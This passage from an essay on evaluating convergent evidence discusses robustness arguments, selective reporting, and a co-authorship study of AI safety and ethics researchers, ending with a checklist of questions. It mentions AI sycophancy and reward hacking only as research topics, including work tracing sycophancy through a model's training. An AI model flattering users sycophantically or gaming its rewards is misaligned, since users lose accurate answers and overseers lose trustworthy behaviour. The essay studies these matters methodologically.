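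*Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) gives a physical example of this problem. Two particle detectors that use different technologies both produce a signal, but the second is so noisy that it has a 50% chance of producing one when there is no particle. Staley considers the agreement worthless as support for the first detector's reliability. The second signal is still some evidence of a particle. If the second detector always produces a signal when a particle is present, its signal doubles the odds that there is one, which is much weaker evidence than agreement between two detectors suggests.

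Staley's remedy is to check that the sources stop agreeing when the thing they are supposed to detect is absent. This is the discriminant validation that Campbell and Fiske required of psychological measures in 1959. Researchers can test a definition this way by trying it on cases that clearly shouldn't count. For instance, if a definition of sycophancy includes a model that accepts a valid correction from a user, researchers in several fields will find sycophancy almost everywhere, and their agreement will be weak evidence.

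People can also create agreement by choosing which fields to mention. Suppose someone checks ten independent fields, each with the original 0.9 probability of supporting the hypothesis if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, and tells us only that at least three support it. This is almost certain if the hypothesis is true, but it also has a 62% chance of happening if the hypothesis is false. The probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.20 to just 0.29. It would have risen to 0.87 if someone had picked three fields in advance and all three had supported the hypothesis.

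### What networks of authors can show

Two fields may agree because one copied the other, so it seems natural to ask whether their members know each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped collaboration between AI safety, which it describes as concentrating on keeping advanced systems under control, and AI ethics, which it describes as more concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms. The study sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by keyword and examined who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

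The researchers also found that the 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

Other results also make the divide look less severe. About half of the authors in the network had keywords from both communities. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Ethics researchers were slightly less connected with each other by this measure, at 15.0% of pairs.

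In *AI Sycophancy*, Moore uses the 83% figure to explain why AI safety researchers and regulated industries have separate vocabularies, and writes that these groups "overwhelmingly cite within their own community". But Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship instead of citations, and they warn that their results do not necessarily show a lack of intellectual exchange. Their 12 conferences are all about AI or language technology, so the study doesn't cover the aviation and medical journals that publish much of the research on automation bias. Their keyword lists include "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law" but neither "sycophancy" nor "automation bias".

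Moore's reference list describes the study correctly, so the mistake was applying an accurate figure to a different pair of communities. The gap Moore describes may well exist. Counting how often papers on sycophancy and papers on automation bias cite each other would be a direct way to look for it.

Even complete separation would not make two fields independent. It makes direct copying less likely, but people who have never met can still learn from the same textbook, study the same public data or start from the same false assumption. Lucas seems to have taken nothing from Campbell, but both drew on earlier writers. The teams that traced sycophancy through the training of the OLMo 3 model worked separately, but any peculiarity of that model would have affected both teams' results.

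Researchers who are in contact can still produce independent evidence. Two laboratories whose members have lunch together every day can take separate measurements with different equipment. If they compare notes only after recording the results, their errors may be more independent than those of two strangers who downloaded the same dataset. A map of co-authors can suggest where to look for a common source, but finding one requires checking the papers' citations, data and assumptions.

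### Questions to ask about a claimed convergence

Few claims of convergence come with enough information to calculate a probability. Someone can still ask what the calculation would need.

| Question | What the answer affects |
|---|---|
| Do all the fields support the same precise statement? | Whether their reports can be combined at all |
| How likely would each field be to report it if it were false? | The likelihood ratio of each report |
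| Did any of them learn it from another, or from the same earlier source? | How much a later report adds to the first |
| What do they all assume, and how doubtful is it? | The chance that they are all wrong together |
| Which rival explanation does the newest report rule out? | Whether it adds more than a repetition would |
| Could their results have disagreed if the world had been different? | Whether the agreement is about the world or only about a model |
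| How many other fields did someone check, and what did those find? | Whether the agreement comes from selection |
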